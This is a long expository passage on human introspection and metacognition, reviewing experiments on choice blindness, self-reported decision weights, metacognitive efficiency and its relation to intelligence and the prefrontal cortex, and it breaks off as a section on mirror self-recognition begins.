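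On the interpretation account, people know their own minds much as they know other people's, by making sense of the evidence. In 1993 the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that children learn to say that others have false beliefs at about the same age as they learn to say that they had one themselves, even if an experimenter tricked them only moments before. Gopnik thought self-knowledge feels direct because everyone is an expert at it, just as a strong chess player seems simply to see that a move is good. Peter Carruthers argued in 2011 that people can introspect their inner speech and mental images, but must interpret these and their behaviour to work out what they believe and want. If this is right, people should make the same kinds of mistakes about themselves as about others, and should often not notice that they are guessing.

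Striking evidence that people interpret their own behaviour comes from Michael Gazzaniga's studies of patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In one test, the half that controls speech saw a chicken claw and the other half saw a snow scene. Asked to choose matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. When asked why, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half had not seen the snow, and seems to have made up a reason without hesitation. This shows that people can interpret their own behaviour without realising it, but not that people with intact brains always do.

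Choice blindness fits the interpretation account most easily, but the other accounts can explain it too. When asked why they chose the photograph they are holding, people may look at the face and say what is attractive about it, as Evans's account would predict. They would do the same whether or not someone had switched the photographs, which would explain why their answers sounded alike. Nichols and Stich could say that the mechanism correctly reported the original preference and people then forgot it. The experiment therefore does not decide between the accounts, and people may well use all of these ways of knowing their minds at different times.

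### Doubts about present experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a more extreme version of this last view. He compares introspection to taking in a poster at a science fair, which people do with their eyes, their memory and whatever else helps, not with a special faculty. He thinks introspective judgments likewise come from a changing mixture of processes, none of which is introspection itself.

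He also doubts that people know their present experience well, although many philosophers have considered this the most secure kind of self-knowledge. He argues that most people think they see a broad area clearly, when they see only one or two degrees clearly at a time, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. People rarely notice this because their eyes move so often. People also disagree about whether they feel their shoes all day or only when they think about their feet, and checking helps little because it makes them think about their feet.

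Some of these disagreements may reflect real differences between people, but this seems unlikely for vision, since most people's eyes work in much the same way.

Reports about very recent thoughts are more accurate in the cases researchers can check. In 1978 Hamilton and Sanford asked people whether pairs of letters, such as MO or RP, were in alphabetical order. Some people said they had run through the letters in between, and the more letters they reported, the longer they had taken. When people said the answer had come automatically, they had answered quickly however far apart the letters were. Young children's reports are much less accurate. In 1995 John Flavell and two colleagues reported that young children often make gross errors about what they have just been thinking, and even about what they are thinking now.

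The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that people usually describe their experience badly at first, but believes they can learn to do it well. Earlier psychologists had asked observers to have an experience without examining it and then to examine it immediately afterward, which is hard for someone who knows what is coming. Hurlburt gives people beepers that sound at random, so they don't know in advance which moment they will have to describe.

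An interviewer then helps them stay with that moment, because people otherwise tend to describe what they usually experience. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel wrote a book together in 2007 about how far to trust the results. In some later studies, people who had been through guided interviews described experiences such as inner speech in ways that matched their brain activity better, which modestly supports Hurlburt. But because his interviewers steer people away from explanations, the method provides little evidence about whether people know why they chose something.

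### Checking reports against a hundred choices

If someone makes enough choices, researchers can work out how much weight they give each consideration and compare this with their own account. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five such studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. People had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

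The standard model of such a choice gives each option a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. The weight is negative for something they dislike, such as traffic. The person chooses the option with the higher value.

People often simplify this. They may go by one attribute alone, or treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or notice only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. They can also combine some of these shortcuts, which makes six possible methods, including the full calculation. Suppose someone compares two homes on three attributes, with weights of 0.6 for size, 0.3 for the kitchen and 0.1 for quiet:

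| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Home B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With the full calculation, A is worth 0.46 and B is worth 0.54, so the person takes B. If they go by size alone, they take A. They also take A if they consider only which home is better on each attribute, because A is better on size and quiet, whose weights add up to 0.7. Researchers can't tell which method a person used from a single choice, but they usually can from a hundred.

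Only 40% of people seemed to use the full calculation. Many earlier researchers on self-knowledge, including Nisbett and Wilson, had assumed that everyone did, so they may have counted some accurate reports as mistakes.

After making their choices, people said how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted the choices:

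| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. But the average correlations stayed high without these people. They also stayed high when the researchers ignored the attributes that people said they had not cared about, so knowing what they had left out does not fully explain people's accuracy.

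People were less good at naming their method. They did much better than the 17% expected from guessing, but between half and two thirds of them were wrong. Many people seem to have used a method consistently for a hundred choices without being able to identify it afterwards. This fits with Norman Maier's experiment, in which people solved the two-cord problem but were wrong about what had helped them. The researchers may have misidentified some people's methods, though, because the method that best fits someone's choices is not always the one they used.

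### What observers could tell

In the other two studies, 421 people tried to work out how someone else had chosen. Each saw all the choices of one person from the earlier studies, which was much more information than Nisbett's observers had. They answered the same questions on that person's behalf and earned a bonus for accuracy. They did quite well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who had made the choices did clearly better without a bonus, at 0.80 and 0.57. They were also 24 to 35% more likely to name the right method, though these differences were only just statistically significant.

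This is good evidence that people have some privileged access to how they choose, but weaker evidence that they get it by introspection. Someone who has lived in a tiny flat may know that they hate small homes, and could report this without having noticed anything about the hundred choices. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such an effect, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and neither were observers more accurate when they resembled the person they were judging in age, background and so on. They accept that this does not rule out the possibility.

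The result counts against any view that people know how they chose only from their own behaviour, since the observers had seen the same behaviour. It does not refute Carruthers, who holds that people can also use their inner speech as evidence. Someone who kept thinking "too small" had a clue that the observers lacked. Evans's account could also explain much of the accuracy about weights, because people can find out how much they care about size by thinking about homes. It explains less about how people could name the method they used, and they were worse at that. But the measures of accuracy for weights and methods are too different for this comparison to settle much.

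Many experts had expected people to know less. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The scientists' prediction of how often people would name the right method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

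The task may have made self-knowledge unusually easy. The table named every attribute that was supposed to matter, so people only had to say how much each had mattered. Someone could do this well without noticing that they tended to choose whatever was on the right, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. People comparing faces have no such table and may struggle to say what attracts them. Little was at stake in the choices, although people in the film study had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The model also assumed that each person kept the same weights and method throughout. The researchers point out that errors in the model would probably make people look less accurate than they were, so this assumption is unlikely to explain the high correlations.

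An undergraduate thesis on food seems to contradict these results. In *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9%, about 61 people, gave the top rank to the attribute that seemed to have influenced their choices most. About 52 would have done so by guessing.

This is a much weaker test. Morris and colleagues found from simulations that they needed a large number of choices to measure one person's weights, and used almost four times as many. Farber also could not match 53.8% of people to any systematic strategy, so the attribute that seemed most important to them may often have been a product of chance. The result is also suspiciously poor, since even strangers guessed people's weights fairly well in the studies of homes, and presumably anyone could guess that taste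 matters to most people choosing food. People may have ranked the attributes by what they thought should matter, such as nutrition, but the measure seems more likely to have been mostly noise. Still, the high correlations come from only two kinds of choice.

### Failures of attention

People's accuracy in the studies by Morris and colleagues ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why. Those who described themselves as reflective and insightful were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who did better on a test of reasoning. But each person's accuracy was measured by a correlation across only nine attributes, which is rough enough that a modest relationship could easily have been missed.

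One possible explanation is that some people were paying more attention to their own thinking. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) argues that inattention may explain many failures of introspection. The title refers to an experiment in which people who are busy with another task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. They see the gorilla easily once they look for it. Morris thinks people would likewise notice some of their mental processes if they attended to them.

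People often judge how common murder is by how easily they can think of cases, usually without realising it. Morris suggests that they could learn to notice themselves searching for cases and finding it easy. They probably could not observe how they retrieve the cases from memory, just as they cannot observe how they perceive depth.

Attending to one's own thinking may take a lot of practice, unlike looking for a gorilla in a video. Steps in a judgment can last only tenths or hundredths of a second, and people have to watch for them while making the judgment. What they find may also be unwelcome. People are used to giving plausible reasons when asked to explain themselves, and may do so without looking any further. If Morris is right, experiments with untrained people show only what people notice by default. Wundt and Titchener also thought that observers needed training.

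Some experimental evidence suggests that attention helps:

- Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick, but an expert interviewer helped people describe some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the switches, compared with about 20% in the original experiment by the researchers' count.
- In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to attend to their spontaneous reactions to different social groups. They could then predict fairly well how they would do on a test that infers such attitudes from the speed of their responses.
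- Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task. Their confidence became more accurate, and this carried over to a memory task.

The interview result is the most dramatic, but describing a choice in detail probably also helps people remember the face. Someone who remembers the face can notice the switch without knowing why they chose it. People who attended to their reactions may have drawn better conclusions from them without observing the attitude itself. Feedback may have taught people which cues to rely on. Many therapists and meditation teachers report that people become aware of thoughts they used to miss, but have no independent way to check this. Morris calls the evidence very limited and treats it as a reason to test the idea, not as proof.

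A good test would have to separate better introspection from better guessing. Morris suggests using the fact that people come to like things they have seen repeatedly, though they rarely give familiarity as a reason. Researchers could train people to attend to their thoughts in general, without mentioning this effect, and see whether they begin to report it. Those people might still guess that familiarity matters, but few would guess that the effect disappears when all the showings of an item come one after another. Someone who could observe their own liking should report that familiarity played a part when the showings were spread out, but not when they came in a row.

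Morris also proposes giving observers the same training and then asking them to explain other people's judgments. If the training helps people explain other people's judgments as much as their own, they have probably learned something about how people think in general rather than how to observe their own thinking.

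## Whether self-monitoring and reflection go with measured intelligence, 2008 to 2026

In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people who did better on a test of reasoning were no better at saying how they had chosen a home or a film. Other researchers have asked more directly whether people who score high on intelligence tests also monitor their thinking more accurately or reflect more on what they want. If they do, these capacities may belong to g, the statistical factor that mental tests share. Results since 2008 range from a strong relationship to none, and much of the difference comes from what researchers measured and how reliably.

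### Stanovich's three minds

The psychologist Keith Stanovich divides the mind into three parts. The *autonomous mind* produces quick responses that need little attention, such as reading a familiar word. The *algorithmic mind* does slow, deliberate thinking, and how well it works depends on abilities such as working memory. The *reflective mind* contains a person's goals, beliefs and habits of thought, and determines whether the person starts thinking deliberately.

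Stanovich holds that intelligence tests measure mainly the algorithmic mind. Most adults who say that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents could do the arithmetic if they tried. In his terms, their algorithmic mind is good enough, but their reflective mind did not prompt them to use it. People taking an intelligence test know they should try hard, so their scores reflect what they can do more than what they usually do.

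Deliberate thinking often involves supposing something one doesn't believe. Someone who asks what would happen if it rained has to keep the imagined rain apart from their knowledge that the sky is clear. Psychologists call this *decoupling*. Stanovich thinks second-order preferences depend on it, because a smoker who would prefer not to want cigarettes has to imagine preferences they don't have and compare them with their actual ones.

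In 2008 Stanovich argued that being able to reflect on one's preferences is different from being motivated to do it. He based the motive on David Velleman's idea that people who act on purpose have a desire to act for reasons, and called it the *master rationality motive*. He expected it to vary between people and to explain why some try harder than others to bring their first-order and second-order preferences into agreement. An intelligent person with little of this motive would be close to what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton.

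Stanovich describes a conflict between preferences in his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, in a passage quoted in the online post *Stanovich on CEV*. John prefers to smoke, but he has a second-order preference: he wishes he preferred not to. He can ask which of the two matters more to him. If the second-order preference matters more, he may see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If smoking matters more, the second-order preference may gradually weaken. Stanovich thinks most people can't go more than about three levels up, and he does not treat the highest level as the true self. He compares a person revising their preferences to sailors repairing a boat at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace others and may be standing on a rotten one.

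He adds that reflection can make people less consistent. While John's preferences conflict, the framing of his options may sway him more easily, so he may break the choice axioms more often than a bee, which has no such conflict. This is plausible for smoking, but it seems a poor explanation of inconsistent choices between lotteries, since few people have second-order preferences about lotteries.

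The distinction between ability and motive is sensible, but it could easily become true by definition. If the reflective mind is defined as whatever explains good thinking that intelligence tests fail to predict, no result could count against the distinction. Testing the theory requires a measure of reflection that is independent of intelligence, and in 2008 Stanovich could cite only preliminary research suggesting that one was possible.

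### How far rational thinking overlaps with intelligence

Psychologists often test rationality with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues measured how far the ability to solve such problems overlaps with intelligence. They gave ten tests of mental ability to 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had some college education. Three tested *fluid intelligence* (reasoning about new problems), three tested working memory, and four tested *attention control*, for example by having people name the colour of a word such as "RED" when it appeared in blue.

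The same people took four rationality tests:

- They solved ten versions of the Wason selection task, the problem with four cards.
- In the conjunction problem, they read about someone who sounds like a feminist and said whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. (She can't be more likely to be both.)
- In one problem about base rates, they judged whether a person picked at random from 996 women and 4 men was a woman, after reading a description that fitted a stereotype of men.
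- In the other, they estimated the chance that someone with a positive test for a rare disease really had it.

Burgoyne and colleagues then extracted a factor from the rationality tests, much as researchers extract g from ability tests. This factor correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence (29% shared variance), 0.56 with fluid intelligence, 0.49 with attention control and 0.44 with working memory. A model that treated rationality and intelligence as the same thing fitted the data much worse than one that treated them as separate. Factors leave out the random error in individual tests, so unreliable tests can't explain why the correlation was so far from 1.

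Attention control fully accounted for the relationship between working memory and rationality, and partly accounted for the one between fluid intelligence and rationality. The researchers suggest that people need attention control in these problems to keep the relevant information in mind and to drop the answer that first occurs to them.

Their rationality factor mostly reflects reasoning about probability. It explained 74% of the variance in conjunction problems and 33% in problems about stereotypes, but only 11% in the card problems, where the average score was less than 1 out of 10.

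The researchers also had to leave out the disease problem, because people who did well on everything else did worse on it. If 1% of people have skin cancer and a test is right 99.5% of the time, whether or not someone has it, then among 100,000 people, 995 with cancer and 495 without it would test positive. A positive result therefore means a 67% chance of cancer. Someone who guessed 50% would be 17 points off, but someone who gave the test's accuracy, 99.5%, as the answer would be more than 32 points off. Perhaps the people who paid more attention to the numbers were misled by them.

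The results fit Stanovich's claim that intelligence tests leave out much of what people need to avoid these mistakes, but they don't show that the missing part is reflection. The study did not measure thinking habits, and some people may avoid the mistakes because they know more about probability. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, in which people with higher intelligence scores more often gave the right answer straight away. Someone can therefore answer correctly without overruling a first impulse.

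Other research supports a separate role for something like rationality. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported that people who did worse on tests of decision making had more bad outcomes in their lives, even when compared with people of similar fluid intelligence. Stanovich and Richard West found in the same year that *myside bias*, the tendency to judge claims in favour of one's own opinions, was not associated with intelligence. These findings are better reasons to accept Stanovich's general claim than the 71% of variance that Burgoyne's two factors did not share. None of this research measured whether people evaluate their own preferences, the kind of reflection involved in second-order preferences.

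### Scoring how well people know when they are right

Researchers have tested more directly whether self-monitoring goes with intelligence by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 two-option questions, and each gets 75 right. Ana feels confident about 60 of her 75 right answers and 5 of her 25 wrong ones. Ben feels confident about 45 of his right answers and 15 of his wrong ones.

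Ben feels confident about 60% of his right answers and 60% of his wrong ones, so his confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. He has a 75% chance of being right whether or not he is confident. Ana is right 92% of the time when she is confident and 43% of the time when she isn't.

One possible score is the share of a person's right answers that they felt confident about, minus the share of their wrong answers that they felt confident about. Ana scores 60 points and Ben 0. But this score depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone's confidence looks more informative on an easy task, because most right answers feel clearly right and the few wrong ones tend to be those that felt doubtful.

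Researchers correct for difficulty using *signal detection theory*, which assumes that each question gives a person an impression that can be represented as a number. Positive numbers favour the first option and negative numbers favour the second. The numbers vary around an average of d′/2 when the first option is right and −d′/2 when the second is right, with a standard deviation of 1. The person picks the option the number favours, and feels confident if the number is further than some distance c from zero.

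If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, then

share of answers that are right = Φ(d′/2)

share of right answers given with confidence = Φ(d′/2 − c) / Φ(d′/2)

share of wrong answers given with confidence = Φ(−d′/2 − c) / Φ(−d′/2)

d′ (read "d prime") measures how well someone does the task. Ana and Ben each got 75% right, which gives them both a d′ of about 1.35. Suppose Cara also gets 75 right and her confidence follows this model exactly. If she feels confident about 60 of her right answers, the formulas imply that she will also feel confident about 14 of her 25 wrong ones, because some misleading impressions are strong.

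Ana felt confident about only 5 of hers. For the model to produce 80% confidence in right answers and 20% in wrong ones, d′ would have to be about 2.7, which is high enough to get 91 questions out of 100 right. This number is Ana's *meta-d′*, the d′ at which the model would produce confidence as informative as hers. Metacognitive efficiency is

efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

| | Right | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ | Efficiency |
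|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 60 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 75 | 45 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 75 | 60 of 75 | 14 of 25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Someone who got 91 right and felt confident about the same shares of right and wrong answers as Ana would have an efficiency of about 1. Their confidence would be as informative as hers, but no more informative than expected from someone who does the task that well.

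An efficiency above 1 means that a person knows something about their answers that they did not use in choosing them. This can happen if they have to answer quickly and realise a moment later that they made a mistake. Ana's score of 2 would be very unusual. Group averages are often close to 1 for simple visual tasks.

Efficiency is also meant to be separate from a person's general level of confidence. If Ana felt confident less often, her efficiency should stay much the same as long as her doubts were still mainly about her wrong answers.

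### Efficient monitoring and reasoning scores

Palmer, David and Fleming (2014), in *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, compared this score with IQ. They tested adults aged 18 to 84 on a visual task and a memory task, and gave 39 of them a short IQ test. The correlation between IQ and efficiency was 0.12 for the visual task (33 people) and 0.11 for the memory task (27 people). Neither was statistically significant, but with so few people the true correlations could be from about −0.25 to 0.45. Efficiency in the memory task did correlate with scores on standard memory tests, at 0.37 to 0.59.

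Filippi, Ceccolini and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function*, tested a much larger group of 330 people aged 7 to 80, about half of them children. In each of 100 trials, participants saw two circles, judged which held more dots and rated their confidence. The program made the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a wrong one. Participants also took tests of reasoning, working memory, planning and resistance to distraction.

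A factor analysis of the nine scores grouped reasoning, working memory and planning into one factor. Reaction times on the distraction task formed a second. Metacognitive efficiency alone formed a third, and shared less than 1% of its variance with the other measures. Separate analyses of children and adults gave similar results. Filippi and colleagues concluded that monitoring relies on different mechanisms from working memory and planning, at least for visual judgments.

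The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because unshared variance includes random error. Coin tosses would also share almost no variance with reasoning scores. The third factor was also based on only one score, so the analysis can't show that it is a general ability to monitor oneself.

In *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,946 sixth-graders in northern China. The students took two verbal and two mathematics tests, then estimated their score on each. Their average scores ranged from 40% to 57%, while their average estimates ranged from 68% to 78%.

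The researchers described each student's estimates with a line that relates them to the actual scores. If a student scores 60, 50, 50 and 40 and guesses 80, 75, 75 and 70, the line's height at their average score of 50 is 75. This height is the student's *general confidence*. The line's slope is half a point of estimate for each point of score. Chen and colleagues call the slope *resolution*, and it measures how well the student's estimates follow the rises and falls in their performance.

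They then tested how much of the difference between students three sets of characteristics could explain, adding them one after another:

| Added to the model | General confidence | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and earlier school results | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Gender, age and family background | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Beliefs and motivation, such as self-esteem | 11.1% | 1.4% |
| All of these | 19.5% | 6.4% |

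The order in which the researchers add factors matters, because the first is credited with anything it shares with the rest. Still, students who did well at school were only slightly more confident and slightly better at telling their good results from their bad ones. Boys were more confident than girls, and boys' estimates followed their scores a little less closely.

These were school tests, not intelligence tests, and four scores are very few for estimating a slope. The resolution figures are therefore weak evidence of how well any particular student monitors their own work. The results for general confidence are more convincing and suggest that students' confidence depends more on how they see themselves than on their ability.

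### How much noise can hide

A weak correlation can mean that two abilities are barely related or that one of them is poorly measured. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 ways of scoring confidence, including meta-d′/d′. All of them passed a basic check, in which every score fell when he randomly altered a few confidence ratings to make them less informative. In one data set, changing 2% of the ratings reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

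He also checked whether the scores depended on task difficulty. Simple scores, such as the difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers, rose sharply as the task became easier. Dividing by the score that signal detection theory predicts removed most of this dependence, although the corrected scores then tended to fall slightly.

The corrected scores were not very stable, however. Rahnev compared the scores of 70 people who did the same visual task on six days. If everyone had kept the same rank from one day to the next, the reliability would be close to 1. For meta-d′/d′, it was:

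| Trials per day | Reliability across days |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.42 |

When he compared odd and even trials instead, all 17 scores were highly reliable with 100 trials or more. A person's efficiency may therefore really change from day to day, perhaps with tiredness or effort, but a score that changes so much is a poor measure of a lasting ability. Average confidence was much more stable, with a reliability above 0.86 however many trials he used. This may be why researchers have found clearer patterns in how confident people are than in how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

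Unreliable scores make correlations look smaller. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Burgoyne and colleagues found a reliability of 0.81 for a widely used test of reasoning with patterns. If stable differences in efficiency correlated at 0.5 with stable differences in reasoning, researchers would typically observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.81) = 0.18 with 50 trials and 0.29 with 400. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, they would need about 30 people if it is 0.5 but about 240 if it is 0.18. Palmer and colleagues had at most 33 people for these comparisons, so they could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.5.

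This objection applies less to Filippi and colleagues' study. With 100 trials, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.22, which they would probably have detected with 330 people. Their result is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong relationship between reasoning and monitoring in this kind of task, but it can't rule out a weak one. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.09, which would take about 1,000 people to detect. These figures assume that the reliability Rahnev found in a single data set also holds for other people and tasks.

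### Whether there is a g for metacognition

If people have a general ability to monitor their thinking, those whose confidence is informative in one task should also do well in others. Earlier studies had mostly found no such correlation between memory and vision, but they were small. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, therefore gave 181 young adults in Grenoble four tasks, each with 40 questions that had two options:

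- *Memory for events*: people learned pairs of words and later picked which of two words had gone with a given one.
- *General knowledge*: they answered questions such as which painter best represents Cubism.
- *Vision*: they judged which of two circles contained more dots.
- *Attention and working memory*: they saw a sequence such as 7A5N2 for one second, then picked the answer that gave the sum of the numbers and the letters, here 14AN.

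Forty questions are too few to measure one person's efficiency well, so Mazancieux and colleagues estimated everyone's efficiency together, using information about the group to constrain each person's score. They also calculated each person's score separately and ran ordinary correlations on those scores.

| Pair of tasks | Estimated together | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and vision | 0.69 | 0.21 |
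| Vision and attention | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Events and attention | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Events and general knowledge | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| General knowledge and attention | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Events and vision | 0.28 | 0.10 |

In the joint analysis, five of the six correlations were clearly above zero, and only the one between memory for events and vision was uncertain. In the simpler analysis, only the two largest remained significant after correction for testing several pairs. Mazancieux and colleagues also simulated data with known correlations and found that the joint method estimated them more accurately when there were only 40 questions, which supports the figures they prefer from the joint analysis. But they adopted that method after collecting the data, in place of the analysis they had preregistered, so their results need confirmation.

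In the simpler analysis, monitoring on the four tasks correlated at 0.15 on average, well below the average of about 0.48 between ordinary mental tests. The joint estimates also average 0.48, but they are not comparable with the figures for mental tests, which come from ordinary scores. Performance on the four tasks correlated at only about 0.14 on average, perhaps because the tasks were so short. The general tendency in monitoring was about as strong as the one in performance, and both were weak.

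The evidence suggests that monitoring is partly general and partly specific to each task. Mazancieux and colleagues think that people may judge their answers partly by how hard the question seems. Anyone can see that two circles with nearly equal numbers of dots are hard to tell apart, or guess that few people know an obscure actor. It is harder to tell just from reading word pairs which ones one will remember. If this is right, general monitoring may depend partly on judging questions rather than on observing one's own thinking.

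Even a strong general factor in monitoring would show only that people who monitor themselves well in one task also do so in others. To connect it with general intelligence (g), researchers would also have to show that these people reason better. Filippi and colleagues looked for that connection in a single task and did not find it.

### What researchers call metacognition

Educational researchers have often used "metacognition" to mean something quite different from metacognitive efficiency. In 2018 Kazuhiro Ohtani and Tetsuya Hisasaka combined 149 samples from 118 articles in a meta-analysis of metacognition, intelligence and school performance. They found that metacognition correlated weakly with intelligence and still predicted school performance after they controlled for intelligence. Both relationships depended on how researchers measured metacognition.

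The difference between task-based and questionnaire measures of metacognition is very large for school performance. According to *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report*, Ohtani and Hisasaka found that metacognition had an average correlation with school performance of 0.53 when researchers scored students on a task, and 0.19 when students filled in a questionnaire about their habits. This means that task scores account for about 28% of the variance in school performance (the correlation squared), and questionnaires for less than 4%.

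The Brazilian experiment reported in the same article suggests that questionnaires are poor measures, though it does not show that the higher figure is closer to the truth. In the experiment, 264 students and graduates answered a questionnaire about how they plan and check their studying, and took a test of planning and checking called Meta-Text. The correlation between the two was 0.002, and only the test predicted participants' self-reported results in Brazil's national school-leaving exam. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) likewise describes the correlation between surveys and measures taken during a task as small and positive at best.

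The second conclusion is less secure. Each Meta-Text question gives an author's aim, five sentences and a text the author made from some of them. Participants choose the sentences they would use themselves, say whether they think their choice was right, and find any mistakes in the author's text. Choosing sentences and finding another person's mistakes require good reading, which exams also test. Participants' judgments of their own answers, the part of the test closest to self-monitoring, did not predict exam results. The test may therefore have predicted the exam mainly because both measure how well people read and reason.

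The same doubt applies, to different degrees, to other scored measures of metacognition. For example, researchers who record students thinking aloud may count a good plan as metacognition, but making one takes some skill at the task. Such measures probably capture something useful about how people work, but they can't show how much of it is separate from intelligence.

Different measures can also give conflicting results on whether monitoring, control and evaluation go together. *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving* (2023) compared three measures. In think-aloud records, people who monitored their work more did not also control or evaluate it more. In a questionnaire about the same task, people who rated themselves highly on one of these skills rated themselves highly on the others too. Perhaps people answer such questions partly from a general impression of how careful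 they are, so their answers suggest a single trait that is hard to find in their behavior.

*Students With High Metacognition Are Favourable Towards Individualism When Anxious* (2022) measured metacognition by questionnaire and by metacognitive efficiency, and found that neither correlated with how well students solved problems. It cites an earlier study in which two measures taken during the task correlated strongly with problem solving and a questionnaire did not. These mixed results fit the pattern in the meta-analysis that a measure predicts performance better the more it depends on doing the task well.

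Psychologists have sometimes taken overconfidence as a sign of low intelligence, because people who know least about a subject tend to overrate themselves most. Son and Hausman advise against this, citing tournament chess players who remained overconfident after years of feedback, and people with depression, who are less overconfident than others without being more intelligent. They conclude that metacognition and intelligence are "related but distinct". That seems right as a summary, but the correlation can be 0.5 or close to zero, depending on which of these things one means by metacognition.

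### Monitoring and the prefrontal cortex

In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues reported that people whose confidence better matched their accuracy in a visual task tended to have more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead. Psychologists also associate parts of the frontal and parietal lobes with general intelligence, so some have suggested that the same mechanisms support both self-monitoring and general intelligence.

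Later studies linked the monitoring of vision and of memory to different brain areas. Mazancieux and colleagues summarise research in which visual monitoring went with the size and activity of the outer part of the anterior prefrontal cortex, while monitoring of memory went with its inner part and with the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain. In 2014 Fleming and colleagues found that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex were worse at judging their visual decisions but not their memories. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it suggests that visual monitoring depends on the region.

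Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, looked for both general and task-specific mechanisms of metacognition in the same people. They scanned 24 adults who judged which of two items was brighter in one task and picked out the one they had seen before in the other. Both tasks used words and abstract shapes, so differences between the tasks could not come from the items. In some blocks people rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In others they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted, which let the researchers separate judging confidence from pressing a button.

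The researchers then trained a program to tell high from low confidence using patterns of brain activity. In the anterior prefrontal cortex, the patterns were specific to vision or memory. In a network along the middle of the brain, a program trained on one task could also recognise confidence in the other. People seem to have both a general signal of confidence and signals specific to the kind of task, which fits the moderate correlations that Mazancieux and colleagues found across tasks.

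The findings about brain size are less certain, because a person's efficiency score changes from day to day while their brain structure hardly does. If the true correlation between them were 0.5 and each person did 400 trials, researchers using meta-d′/d′ would typically observe a correlation of about 0.32, and would need about 70 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The studies of monitoring that Mazancieux and colleagues reviewed, most of which used brain imaging, had between 23 and 52 participants. Some of these findings may still be correct, because studies that keep everyone's accuracy at the same level can use simpler scores, which Rahnev found to be more stable. He recommends very large samples for future comparisons with brain structure.

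## Whether self-reflection is what makes human intelligence general

Correlations between self-monitoring and test scores only compare people with one another, so they cannot show whether self-reflection explains why people solve so many more kinds of problems than other animals do. People who think self-reflection is central to human intelligence therefore rely on other arguments. Some say that humans are the only animals that reflect on themselves. Others say that people must be able to report their thoughts in order to cooperate and learn from one another, or that an agent that cannot question its aims can be clever only about how to achieve them.

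### Recognising oneself in a mirror

One argument is that self-reflection probably makes human intelligence general, because people solve far more kinds of problems than other animals and only people think about themselves and their own minds. The argument depends on other animals lacking this ability, and the best-known evidence on that comes from the American psychologist Gordon Gallup.

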